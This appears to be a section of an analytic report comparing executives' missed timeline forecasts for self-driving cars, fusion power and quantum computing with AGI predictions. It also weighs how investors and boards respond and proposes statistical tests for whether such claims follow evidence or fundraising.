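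An interview published shortly before a company goes public can also become part of its prospectus. Playboy published such an interview with Google's founders in 2004, and Google responded by adding the full text to its registration statement. This made the founders' casual remarks subject to the same strict liability as the company's accounts.

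## Self-driving cars and the cost of missed predictions

Securities law rarely punishes an executive just because a forecast was wrong, but a missed date can damage the executive's credibility. Investors may pay less next time, and staff and customers may stop listening. Defenders of AI executives sometimes argue that this risk keeps executives honest about timelines. Self-driving cars are a good test of that argument because companies gave dates, most of those dates have passed, and anyone can see whether a car has a driver.

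### What the companies promised

Google made one of the earliest promises. In September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that people could "count on one hand" the years before "ordinary people can experience this", according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. That headline went well beyond what he said, as did Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012), which said he had predicted robot cars "for everyone". *Google’s self-guided car isn’t just about automobiles* (Naughton, 2012) reported only that the company intended to bring the cars to market in five years.

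| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Situation at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars within five years | Volunteers in Phoenix could ride, with an employee behind the wheel |
| October 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | On sale in about four years | Not on sale |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Drivers still had to supervise |
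| November 2017 | General Motors (GM) | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | No launch |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None |
| July 2025 | Elon Musk | Robotaxis for probably half the US population by the end of 2025 | A small service in two areas, with employees in the cars |

Google's project later became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Brin's prediction was about three years too early, or roughly right if rides with an employee at the wheel count.

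Urmson ran Google's project when he gave his four-year horizon. He told reporters he wanted his 12-year-old son not to need a driver's licence, Fortune (2015) reported, though most car executives expected a commercial driverless car to take a decade or more. By 2019 he had founded his own company, Aurora, and become much more cautious. He expected robot cars in a handful of places in five to ten years, and everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles about five years later, so his shorter-term forecast has held up well. Aurora announced new investment from Hyundai the same week he gave that forecast, which suggests that an executive can raise money without promising that everything will change next year.

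Musk predicted shorter waits for full autonomy even as the technology fell further behind his forecasts. In October 2015 he said it was about three years away, and in December about two. From 2018 he usually expected it within about a year, and he repeated that forecast every year from 2019 to 2023. One of his earliest forecasts was among his most accurate. In October 2014 he predicted that in 2023 someone would be able to fall asleep in a car and wake up at their destination. Tesla first carried passengers without an employee in the car in January 2026, and only in Austin, so that forecast was about two or three years too early, compared with eight years for the one from December 2015.

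Sincere optimism could explain the repeated misses, but some of Tesla's claims about its existing cars are harder to excuse. According to Fortune (2025), the company launched its "Full Self-Driving" option in 2016 with a staged video and claimed that the technology already existed and only needed validation. Tesla has since replaced the car's computer twice and abandoned its original approach to the software. The staged video is better evidence of deception than any of the missed dates, because Tesla knew how it had made the video.

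### The robotaxi pitch and the share sale

At a Tesla investor event about self-driving on 22 April 2019, Musk said he was "very confident" that the company would have robotaxis the next year, and expected more than a million of them, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. Axios' *Tesla's long-shot robotaxi plan* (2019) adds that he said regulators would approve them somewhere, but not everywhere.

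Reisinger (2019) reports in *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event* that Musk predicted each car would earn $30,000 a year in gross profit, of which Tesla would keep 30%. A million cars would bring Tesla $9 billion a year, more than twice its total gross profit in 2018. Tesla's shares fell 3.9% that day to $262.75.

Tesla needed money. Two days after the event, Tesla (2019) told shareholders that it had lost $702 million in the first quarter and that its cash had fallen by $1.5 billion, to $2.2 billion. Musk had said several times in 2018 that the company would not have to raise capital again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla raises $2.35 billion in boosted debt and stock offerings* (2019). But on 2 May, Tesla announced plans to raise about $2 billion.

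That day Musk made the case for robotaxis to the offering's buyers on a call closed to the public. He told them that self-driving was key to making Tesla a half-trillion-dollar company, according to two people who dialled in and spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Transport Topics carried as *Autonomous Tech Could Make Tesla $500 Billion Company, CEO Elon Musk Says*. At the offer price of $243 a share, Tesla was worth about $43 billion. Musk's forecast was part of the sales pitch, whereas critics of AI executives usually have to infer a link between a forecast and a fundraising round from their timing.

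Tesla was more careful in writing than Musk was on the call, and investors who compared the two could have noticed. Its letter to shareholders described the robotaxi plan but gave no date. The business summary in Tesla's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2019) mentions improved Autopilot options and several future vehicles but not robotaxis. Tesla also warned there that its guidance had "in the past been inaccurate in certain respects".

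Investors wanted more than Tesla was offering, and the company raised $2.7 billion, according to *Tesla closes $2.7 billion mixed offering of shares, debt* (Mukherjee, 2019). Many may have given the robotaxis little weight. The offer price was 7.5% below the share price after the April event, and analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times mostly welcomed the sale because it relieved worries about cash. About two-thirds of the money was debt, which Tesla had to repay with interest whether or not the robotaxis came. Lenders could convert the debt into shares, but would profit from doing so only if the share price rose above about $310. Musk bought about $25 million of the shares, which is some evidence that he believed in the company, though the purchase was small for him.

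No robotaxis arrived in 2020, but Tesla had no trouble raising money. Tesla (2020) announced another share sale that February at $767 a share, more than three times the price nine months earlier. In November the company's market value passed $500 billion. Musk had predicted that valuation but expected robotaxis to justify it. Instead, Tesla had become profitable and was selling many more cars, so investors who had bought because of the robotaxis still made a great deal of money.

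### The cars in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in several American cities. Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October it announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). It completed 1.53 million rides in California in September, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The technology works, but Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California, so the service may still be expensive to run.

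Tesla runs cars without an employee on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but still uses safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. By 4 December it had registered 1,958 vehicles for driverless service in Texas, though not all of them carry passengers at any one time. That is about 0.2% of the million that Musk promised for 2020. The Texas fleet is growing fast, however, and now has more registered vehicles than Waymo's there.

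### Who paid for the misses

GM lost far more on robotaxis than its investors lost by giving up on them. The company bought control of the start-up Cruise in 2016. In November 2017 it told investors that it would launch robotaxi fleets in 2019, according to Reuters' *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). In 2018 a person with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology told The Information that wide use in major cities was probably a decade away. GM missed the 2019 date and then made larger promises. International Business Times reported that GM's outlook in October 2021 included $50 billion a year from Cruise by the end of the decade. Cruise was at one point valued at more than $30 billion.

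In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle struck her. Regulators suspended its licence to operate without drivers in California, the chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff. Federal regulators fined it $1.5 million for failing to disclose details of the crash, according to NBC Washington's *From growth to gone*. Mathews (2024) reports that for more than a year GM's executives kept saying the cars would soon return, but in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis. By then Cruise had lost more than $10 billion and brought in less than $500 million, according to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

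GM's shares rose about 3% on the news and ended the week flat. A Wells Fargo analyst explained that most investors had already stopped counting Cruise in GM's value. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* (Panday, 2024). Mary Barra, who had led GM throughout, stayed on, but nearly 2,300 Cruise employees did not know whether they would keep their jobs.

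Ford promised in 2016 to have driverless cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2022 it shut Argo AI, which it owned jointly with Volkswagen, and said it saw no path to profit for a number of years.

Tesla has also faced legal consequences, though mostly for how it described its products. In August 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that buyers of Full Self-Driving in the state could sue as a group. That December, California's motor vehicle regulator found Tesla's marketing of its driver-assistance systems misleading, and Tesla avoided a suspension of its sales licence by changing the wording. A court dismissed the case that shareholders brought over Musk's forecasts. Regulators likewise fined Cruise for what it left out about a crash, not for its plan to launch in 2019.

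Tesla and Cruise both missed their dates repeatedly, so missed dates cannot explain why Tesla kept its investors and Cruise closed. The difference in their funding explains more. Cruise spent about $20 for every dollar it earned and depended on its parent company, GM, which could end the project with one decision. Tesla's customers bought the cars anyway, and many paid extra for self-driving software before it could drive unsupervised, which helped fund its development. Waymo also took much longer than Google had hoped, but Alphabet could afford to keep funding it. Safety also mattered, as GM might have kept Cruise going for longer without the 2023 crash.

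### Do bad forecasts end careers?

Company boards seem to notice bad forecasts, at least when the company is performing poorly. In *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*, Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012) found that chief executives of such companies were more likely to lose their jobs if their earnings forecasts had larger errors. This was true whether the forecasts were too high or too low, which suggests that boards treated errors as a sign of poor judgment and were not just punishing disappointing results. The effect was concentrated among executives whom boards could remove easily.

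Musk fits the exception because he owns about a fifth of Tesla, has a devoted following among its shareholders, and led the company to enormous growth while his forecasts kept failing. The founders of several AI companies also have unusual control over them, so their boards might not be able to punish them for a bad AGI forecast.

Investors can punish a poor forecaster without removing them, by giving less weight to their later forecasts. Hutton and Stocken (2009) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings forecasts from companies with a record of accuracy. But AGI forecasts are much harder to check than earnings forecasts, so AI executives rarely build up such a record.

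Public commentators seem to escape blame even more easily. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the others. When their forecasts failed, many experts said that they had nearly been right, or that their prediction would still come true and only the timing was off. The timing excuse is a poor defence of a timeline claim, which is a prediction about timing. It is persuasive for self-driving cars because it is partly true. The forecasters were right that the cars would come, and people who remember only that will overrate them.

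### AI forecasts that have come due

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline passed that September. The prediction was almost certainly wrong for the industry as a whole, since Microsoft's chief executive had said in April that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in his own company's projects. In October, Amodei said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, though he had not limited it to them in March.

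Amodei's forecast looks better as a prediction of where programming was heading. By METR's measure, AI can complete far longer tasks than it could when he spoke, and coding tools have made Anthropic one of the fastest-growing companies in history. He seems to have been more wrong about how quickly programmers everywhere would change their habits than about what the models could do. A similar forecast he made in 2023 has held up better. He told Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and by 2026 many users would have agreed that it did.

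Altman's forecast for 2025 was easier to defend because he promised less. In the January post where he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he also wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did arrive, and programmers in particular used them widely by December. The effect on most companies' output was much harder to see. Even OpenAI's own agents still often needed human help with longer research tasks in September 2026. Altman could fairly say that he had been right about agents being useful and had said only that they "may" change companies' output.

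Musk's prediction was the clearest miss. In April 2024 he said AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025, and it was not. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. His date had slipped by about a year in nearly two years, a slower rate than in his self-driving forecasts, where the date often slipped a year for every year that passed.

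None of the three had trouble raising money afterwards. Anthropic's valuation rose from tens of billions of dollars in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Musk's xAI announced a $20 billion round in the first week of January 2026, days after his deadline passed. Investors may have discounted the forecasts from the start, or decided that fast progress mattered more than an exact date.

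Trust is harder to measure than funding. Sceptics still cite Amodei's prediction about code as a reason not to believe him, but many of them doubted him before he made it. Someone who ignored him because he missed the deadline would have been badly prepared for the following year.

### When credibility is really at stake

An executive has more to lose from a missed date if it comes soon and the company has little else to show. Suppose that a bold forecast is worth 10 units to a company now, and that the executive privately thinks it has an 80% chance of failing. If it fails and investors hold it against the company, the loss is 30 units. They do so half the time if the business is struggling but only a fifth of the time if it is thriving. The executive discounts later losses at 20% a year, which gives these expected costs:

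| Time until the forecast falls due | Struggling company | Thriving company |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 years | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Only a struggling company with a six-month deadline would lose more than the 10 units it gains. In every other case, the company gains more than it loses from the forecast, even though the executive expects it to fail. Most frontier labs fit the table's thriving category, and their AGI dates are usually years away, so fear of embarrassment does little to restrain them. A vague claim such as "very soon" has no deadline to miss.

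The penalty for a missed prediction would be much larger for a company that had to ask the same investors for more money before it ran out. OpenAI is closer to that position than Anthropic, and investors have already reacted to OpenAI's disappointing sales. Because investors can check sales every quarter, executives have more reason to be careful when predicting next year's revenue than when predicting when AI will surpass people.

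Investors can also use a near deadline to infer what an executive believes. If the head of the struggling company thought the six-month forecast had only a 20% chance of failing, its expected cost would be 2.7 units instead of 11.0, and the forecast would be well worth making. Investors who knew these figures could conclude that an executive willing to make the forecast probably believed it. They could not conclude this at a thriving company, where even an executive who expected to be wrong would gain from making the forecast.

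## Fusion and quantum computing: breakthroughs that stay near

Driverless cars arrived years late, but no fusion plant has yet supplied a customer with electricity, though physicists have forecast fusion power since the 1950s. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Sceptics often compare AGI to fusion because fusion is the standard example of a receding horizon, a forecast in which the predicted date stays the same number of years away as time passes.

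An honest forecaster can keep saying for years that a breakthrough is 20 years away, though this can look like bad faith. Suppose researchers need a single breakthrough and have a 5% chance of making it in any year. The average wait is 20 years, and if nothing has happened after a decade, the average remaining wait is still 20 years. After 60 years without a breakthrough, the 5% estimate becomes hard to believe, because it implied about a 95% chance of success by then. The forecaster should then conclude that the yearly chance is lower and the wait longer.

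### Twenty years away since 1955

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the best-known early forecast in 1955, when he told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion "within the next two decades", as Gateway House quotes him. Time reported that some scientists there thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted it was conservative. At the next conference, according to Modern Power Systems, someone asked how much longer he expected it to take, and he answered "twenty minus two". Because he did not push the date back, it was clear in 1975 that he had been wrong.

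Later forecasters pushed their dates back. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from 60 years in the field that the promised wait grew with the age of the research, from one decade when the programmes had run for a decade to two decades after two and three after three. Someone who knows only how long the work has already taken should make roughly the same forecast. With no reason to think the project is in its first half rather than its second, they should give even odds that the rest will take at least as long as the work so far.

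Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that said how far off fusion was. Adding their trend figures to the year of the forecast gives the date researchers were expecting:

| Year of forecast | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

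Over the full 30 years the expected date slipped by more than 28, which is almost a perfect receding horizon. In the last ten it did not slip at all. Takeda and his colleagues conclude that the old joke is wrong, but their data are weak. They counted the joke itself as a forecast, so an article that mentioned fusion "always" being 50 years away went in as 50. The straight-line trends they fitted were not statistically significant, though the curved ones were. Takeda also co-founded a fusion company, as he told Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*

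### Dates that depended on money

Some of the missed dates came with a condition. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave five dates for a demonstration power plant, depending on how much the government spent:

| Plan | Funding | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|
| I | An arbitrary level of research | Might never be built |
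| II | Growing, but too slow to start projects on time | Early 21st century |
| III | Ample but limited | Late 1990s |
| IV | Limits are a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | Every reasonable request met at once | Around 1990 |

The agency put the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a $20 billion, 20-year effort, but the government never carried it out, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004). Dean had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan. In 1983 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that funding was below what the act had envisioned. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) shows that budget requests rose until 1985 and then fell sharply, while congressional committees kept praising the goal.

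The forecast of a plant in the late 1990s was never tested, because its funding condition was never met. Nobody knows whether the money would have produced a working plant, and the planners had an interest in believing it would.

A listener who wants a date also has to estimate how likely the condition is to be met. Suppose the planners were right that fusion had a 70% chance by 1998 if Congress paid for two decades, but there was only a 20% chance that Congress would. The chance of a plant by 1998 was then about 14%, plus a little for success on a smaller budget. The document would have been honest, but someone who remembered only "1998" from it would have been badly misled.

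Forecasters can also use conditions as excuses. The 1976 planners stated their funding condition in advance and in dollars, so anyone could check it against the budget. Forecasters deserve less patience if they first mention funding after missing the date, or if they keep assuming money that doesn't come. In 1990 a government panel set 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, assuming the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Dean reports that Congress provided $244 million in 1996.

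If AGI does not arrive by the dates they have given, heads of frontier labs will find it harder than fusion researchers to blame a lack of funding, though they may be able to blame a shortage of chips or electricity. The whole 1976 fusion programme would cost roughly $75 billion in today's money, less than Anthropic raised in one day when it listed its shares.

### What ignition changed

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got about three megajoules of energy out of a fusion reaction, more than the roughly two megajoules its laser had delivered to the fuel. But the laser needed some 300 megajoules to fire, according to EnergyNow (2023), so the reaction released about 1% of the energy used to produce it.

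The result was a real breakthrough, and the laboratory has since repeated it. Dean's 2004 history gives the target for ignition as around 2010, so the result came about 12 years late. Building a power plant is a much larger step. Scientists told Gizmodo that the laser fires one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second, or 864,000 a day. The laboratory built the machine for national security experiments and never meant it to produce power efficiently. "Net energy" can refer to the fuel alone or to the whole plant, and anyone who took the news as a sign that fusion electricity was close would have confused the two.

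### Helion's promise to Microsoft

Private fusion companies have made more specific promises. Helion, which Sam Altman has backed, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from a fusion plant called Orion. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports that Helion committed to opening the plant by 2028 and supplying 50 megawatts by 2029, with financial penalties for failing to deliver. Most competitors aim for the 2030s. A contract with penalties is stronger evidence of a company's confidence than an interview because missing the deadline costs money, though the size of Helion's penalties is not public.

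The date helped Helion raise money. It has raised $1.5 billion since 2013, including $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. Neuhauser also shows how the promises have softened:

- Helion first said that Polaris, its prototype, could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson said it would generate electricity later that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). By September 2026 the company had replaced "net electricity" with "electricity from fusion", which a machine can produce while consuming far more than it generates.
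- Helion (2025) said it was on track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028. Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now promises only "initial operations beginning in 2028", without defining them.

A Helion executive said in summer 2026 that Orion would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. This is a smaller change than it looks, because the company had always allowed for a period of building up to full power. The new wording, "initial operations," matters more, because a plant could start operating without sending Microsoft any electricity. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the chief executive, David Kirtley, was still promising "first electrons to the grid in 2028" and calling the target aggressive.

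Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Helion is too hopeful or is managing its investors, because it publishes little data. John Slough, whose research led to the company, told Scientific American that its plasma would become unstable before it produced enough fusion. Kirtley replied that Slough's models were out of date and ignored how fast the pulses are. Helion is nonetheless building the plant, and the expense suggests that it believes its own claims. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that the company added $35 million to the round a week after Neuhauser's article, so the softer wording had not driven every investor away.

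Polaris may still work, and Helion has two years left to connect Orion to the grid. If Helion fails, Microsoft will know, whereas most people who have heard an AGI forecast can't expect to find out so clearly whether it was wrong.

### Quantum roadmaps and a fall in share prices

Quantum computers use the physics of very small things to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers impractically long. Their makers also promise a breakthrough, but some publish a schedule of steps towards it. In 2020 IBM said it would build processors with 127 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2021, 433 in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2023. It unveiled all three on schedule.

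Those steps were easy to check, but they measured size rather than usefulness. Qubits make frequent errors, which can leave even a large machine unable to do much. IBM addressed this in a later roadmap by promising a computer in 2029 with 200 error-corrected qubits that can run 100 million operations, and it listed the test processors due before then. Google's roadmap has six milestones, from a calculation beyond ordinary computers to a large error-corrected machine. In December 2024 Google showed that its error rate fell as it used more qubits to protect each piece of information, which is something a useful machine will need. With these intermediate steps, an observer can notice a delay years before the final date. OpenAI's goals of an AI research intern and then an AI researcher also provide a step to check along the way, whereas "AGI soon" does not.

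Timeline estimates can move the share prices of quantum computing companies. In January 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that 15 years would be early for very useful quantum computers, that 30 would be late and that many people would believe 20. The next day, shares in the quantum computing companies IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave fell by between 36% and 45%.

Huang had announced no new result, so this is unusually clear evidence that a remark about timing can move prices. At the 20% discount rate in the earlier valuation example, a 40% fall corresponds to a delay of just under three years. Moving the payoff from five years away to 20 would have cut its value by 94%. Investors therefore seem to have given Huang's forecast only partial weight, or never to have believed the nearest dates. Some may have been waiting for a reason to sell, since the shares had soared in the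 preceding weeks.

Huang had a commercial interest in the question, because Nvidia sells the conventional chips that quantum computers might one day compete with. D-Wave's chief executive, who said Huang was wrong, had an even more direct interest. By June, Huang sounded much more hopeful, saying quantum computing was reaching an inflection point. Timeline claims can evidently move markets in both directions, even when they come from someone outside the field.

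### Hype cycles and deep hype

Sociologists of expectations study how a promise can attract money and staff, and make competitors afraid of being left out, before anyone knows whether it is true. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on this work, including a finding by van Lente, Spitters and Peine that hype lasts longer for technologies with vague or general uses. When one use disappoints, promoters can point to another. On this account, hype about AGI should last especially long, because AGI is supposed to do nearly everything.

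The consultancy Gartner popularised a simpler picture, the hype cycle, in which expectations rise to a peak, collapse into disillusionment and then settle at a realistic level. Belsunces Gonçalves cites critics who call it a folk theory, inaccurate and too simple. In Takeda's data on fusion, for example, researchers' hopes faded from the 1980s to the 2000s and then rose again before anyone had a product. The curve also has no dates, so someone who hears a bold forecast cannot use it to tell whether expectations have already peaked.

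Belsunces Gonçalves proposes "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that extend so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them now. The paper names AGI as the leading example and compares it to fusion and quantum computing. Whether the description fits depends on the claim:

| Claim | When events could refute it | Deep hype? |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any human by around the end of 2025 | It has already failed | No |
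| Anthropic, 2025: powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 | No |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025: AI that matches people at any task in five to ten years | 2035 | Hardly |
| Altman, 2024: superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Perhaps 2030, perhaps 2038 or later | Partly |
| Masayoshi Son, 2025: AGI "very, very soon" | Never | Yes |

Several of the claims that Belsunces Gonçalves collects name a year, so they are poor examples of an undefined future. In 2011, for example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That date was distant then, but it is now little more than a year away.

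Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that the concept describes the industry, not each speaker. When one date fails, someone else names another, and the industry keeps promising a breakthrough soon. That is a fair description of fusion, where no single forecaster had to keep moving the date. But because it is a claim about how dates change over time, supporting it requires a record of many forecasts, not a handful of quotations.

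A bigger weakness in the paper's argument is that it treats AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", which assumes the answer to the question that timeline claims are about. A distant promise that nobody can check yet isn't necessarily hype. Critics can also misjudge how close a technology is. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, called self-driving cars perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology and placed safe, reliable ones beyond the immediate horizon. Waymo had opened its driverless service in Phoenix four years earlier.

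### Why AI is not fusion

Unlike fusion companies, AI companies already sell working products. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in more than $100 billion a year at their recent pace. By METR's measure, AI can complete far longer software tasks than it could in early 2025. A forecaster who expects AGI to slip simply because fusion did ignores these differences.

Fusion researchers also made measurable progress. Dean reports that they improved the confinement of hot plasma, which a reactor depends on, several million-fold within about two decades. But they still had nothing to sell, because a fusion plant is worthless until it produces more electricity than it consumes. They had to persuade governments, and later investors, to pay for each step in advance. AI has no such threshold. A model that can do a tenth of a programmer's work is already worth paying for, and the revenue helps to fund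 the next one.

AGI itself may still have a threshold. If it requires good judgment on tasks nobody knows how to score, AI could keep improving at software for years without reaching it. The useless evaluations that AI models designed for METR suggest this kind of judgment is lagging. An executive could keep pointing to real progress while pushing back the predicted date of AGI, as fusion scientists did with theirs. But the executive would have a profitable business in the meantime, which the fusion scientists did not, and so would have less need for the prediction to be right.

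## Testing whether the claims follow interest or evidence

Critics and defenders of AI executives can both find quotations that suit them, so comparing many statements systematically would be more useful than quoting a few. A researcher could check whether an executive gives different dates to different audiences, predicts earlier dates around funding rounds, keeps pushing the date back, held the same view before having a company to promote, and turns out to be right. Some evidence exists on all five questions, but an honest executive could also produce most of the patterns that look suspicious.

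### Different audiences in the same month

One test is to compare the dates an executive gives investors and regulators for the same level of AI ability. The dates should be about the same if the executive is reporting the evidence, but investors should get an earlier one if the executive is tailoring forecasts, because regulators might respond to an early date with limits. The statements should come from the same month, since new results could otherwise explain a difference.

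Sam Altman's statements to different audiences in January 2025 offer the best test. He wrote publicly that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, then told his followers to lower their expectations. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* cites a New York Times report that he also told Donald Trump, shortly before the inauguration, that the industry would deliver AGI during the new administration. These statements are compatible, but Altman gave a deadline only to Trump. He may have chosen it to win Trump's support, or he may have put an honest estimate of a few years in terms that a president would care about.

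Dario Amodei gave dates to both the public and officials. In January 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal he was "relatively confident" that AI would gradually become better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years, meaning by 2027 or early 2028. In March, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, but said elsewhere in the same document that it would be built by January 2029. The gap between the dates in that document is larger than the gap between what Amodei told the newspaper and what Anthropic told the government.

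Wording also varies when the audience stays the same. Demis Hassabis said on a podcast in January 2025 that AGI was "probably a handful of years away", and in March he publicly put it at five to ten years. If ordinary variation is this large, a researcher could not detect an audience effect of a few months from a handful of quotations. Engineers are the hardest audience to study because companies rarely publish what they tell staff. Hassabis called AGI "close at hand" in his August 2026 memo but gave no date to compare with his public one.

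Lawyers can create differences too, as they probably did when Anthropic wrote its prospectus. An executive who expects remarks to leak also has a reason to stay consistent. Suppose a candid executive would give two audiences matching dates 90% of the time, and a strategic one would do so 60% of the time. If a listener starts at 50% for each, matching dates raise the probability that the executive is candid to 60%, and differing dates raise the probability that the executive is strategic to 80%. Matching dates are therefore weak evidence of sincerity, while a clear mismatch would be fairly strong evidence against it.

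Private documents could show a mismatch between what executives say publicly and what their companies expect. Elon Musk's lawsuit made public OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which showed what OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. It would be much stronger evidence if a company's internal budget assumed AGI in 2035 while its chief executive was telling investors 2028.

Accounts of private meetings can show an executive's motive without showing when that executive expects AGI. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed ways to avoid an arms race between AI developers, and recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Someone who thinks AGI is near could ask that as readily as someone who only wants to get rich. Documents from lawsuits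 should also be read with care, because each side quotes the ones that help its case.

### Why almost every claim comes near a funding round

Critics often point out that a bold claim came shortly before a company raised money. A researcher might test for a pattern by counting the claims made within 90 days of a funding round. But if the company raises money every six months, the count is useless, because nearly every day of the year is within 90 days of a round.

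OpenAI's fundraising in 2026 illustrates the problem. The company announced in February that it was raising $110 billion, raised $122 billion in March, filed confidentially for a public offering in June, received offers from investors in September and was raising money again in November. Every day of the year falls within 90 days of at least one of these events, including the day in July when Altman said the world was in the singularity.

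The count would be more useful for a company that raised money every two years, because the same windows would cover only about a quarter of the days. Ten unrelated claims would all fall inside them by chance about one time in a million.

For companies that raise money often, a researcher could instead compare the dates executives forecast shortly before a deal, perhaps within 30 days, with the dates they forecast at other times. If an executive's forecasts typically vary by a year for ordinary reasons, and fundraising brings them forward by six months, the researcher would need about 63 forecasts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few executives have given that many dated forecasts with a consistent definition.

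Even if executives clearly made bolder claims around fundraising, the pattern would have an innocent explanation. A lab that trains an impressive model has reason to expect AGI sooner, and investors have reason to fund it. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies investing the most often make the most aggressive timeline claims, so the forecasts and the spending can reinforce each other. Listeners have so far been able to infer very little about motives from timing, because Altman has made both bold and cautious statements around big deals.

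### Which way the dates move

A researcher can plot the date an executive predicts for AGI against the date of the prediction. A slope of 0 means the executive has kept to the same date. A slope of 1 means the predicted date slips by a year every year. A negative slope means the executive keeps moving the date earlier.

Marcus, in *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, accuses Amodei of quietly moving his predictions back. He points out that Amodei was already talking about two or three years in August 2023, and asks whether always hinting at that distance is a way to raise Anthropic's valuation. Three of Amodei's statements allow a rough check:

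| Date of statement | What Amodei forecast | Period implied | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A model that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, in two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 | February 2026 |
| January 2025 | Models that gradually get better than people at almost everything, over two or three years | January 2027 to January 2028 | July 2027 |
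| January 2026 | "Powerful AI", possibly in one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028 | July 2027 |

The midpoint moved 17 months later in the 17 months between the first two statements, a slope of exactly 1. The pattern Marcus described was therefore present when he wrote in early 2025. Over the next year the midpoint did not move. Over the whole period it moved 17 months in 29, a slope of about 0.6.

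The definition also changed. Marcus treats the 2023 statement as a forecast of AGI, but Amodei was describing a much weaker system and said the answer depended on the threshold. A forecaster who expects one milestone in 2026 and a harder one in 2027 has not pushed back either date. Without the 2023 statement, the slope is 0 but rests on only two forecasts. Marcus's complaint about journalists is easier to defend, because interviewers who repeated Amodei's newer date could have asked him about the older one.

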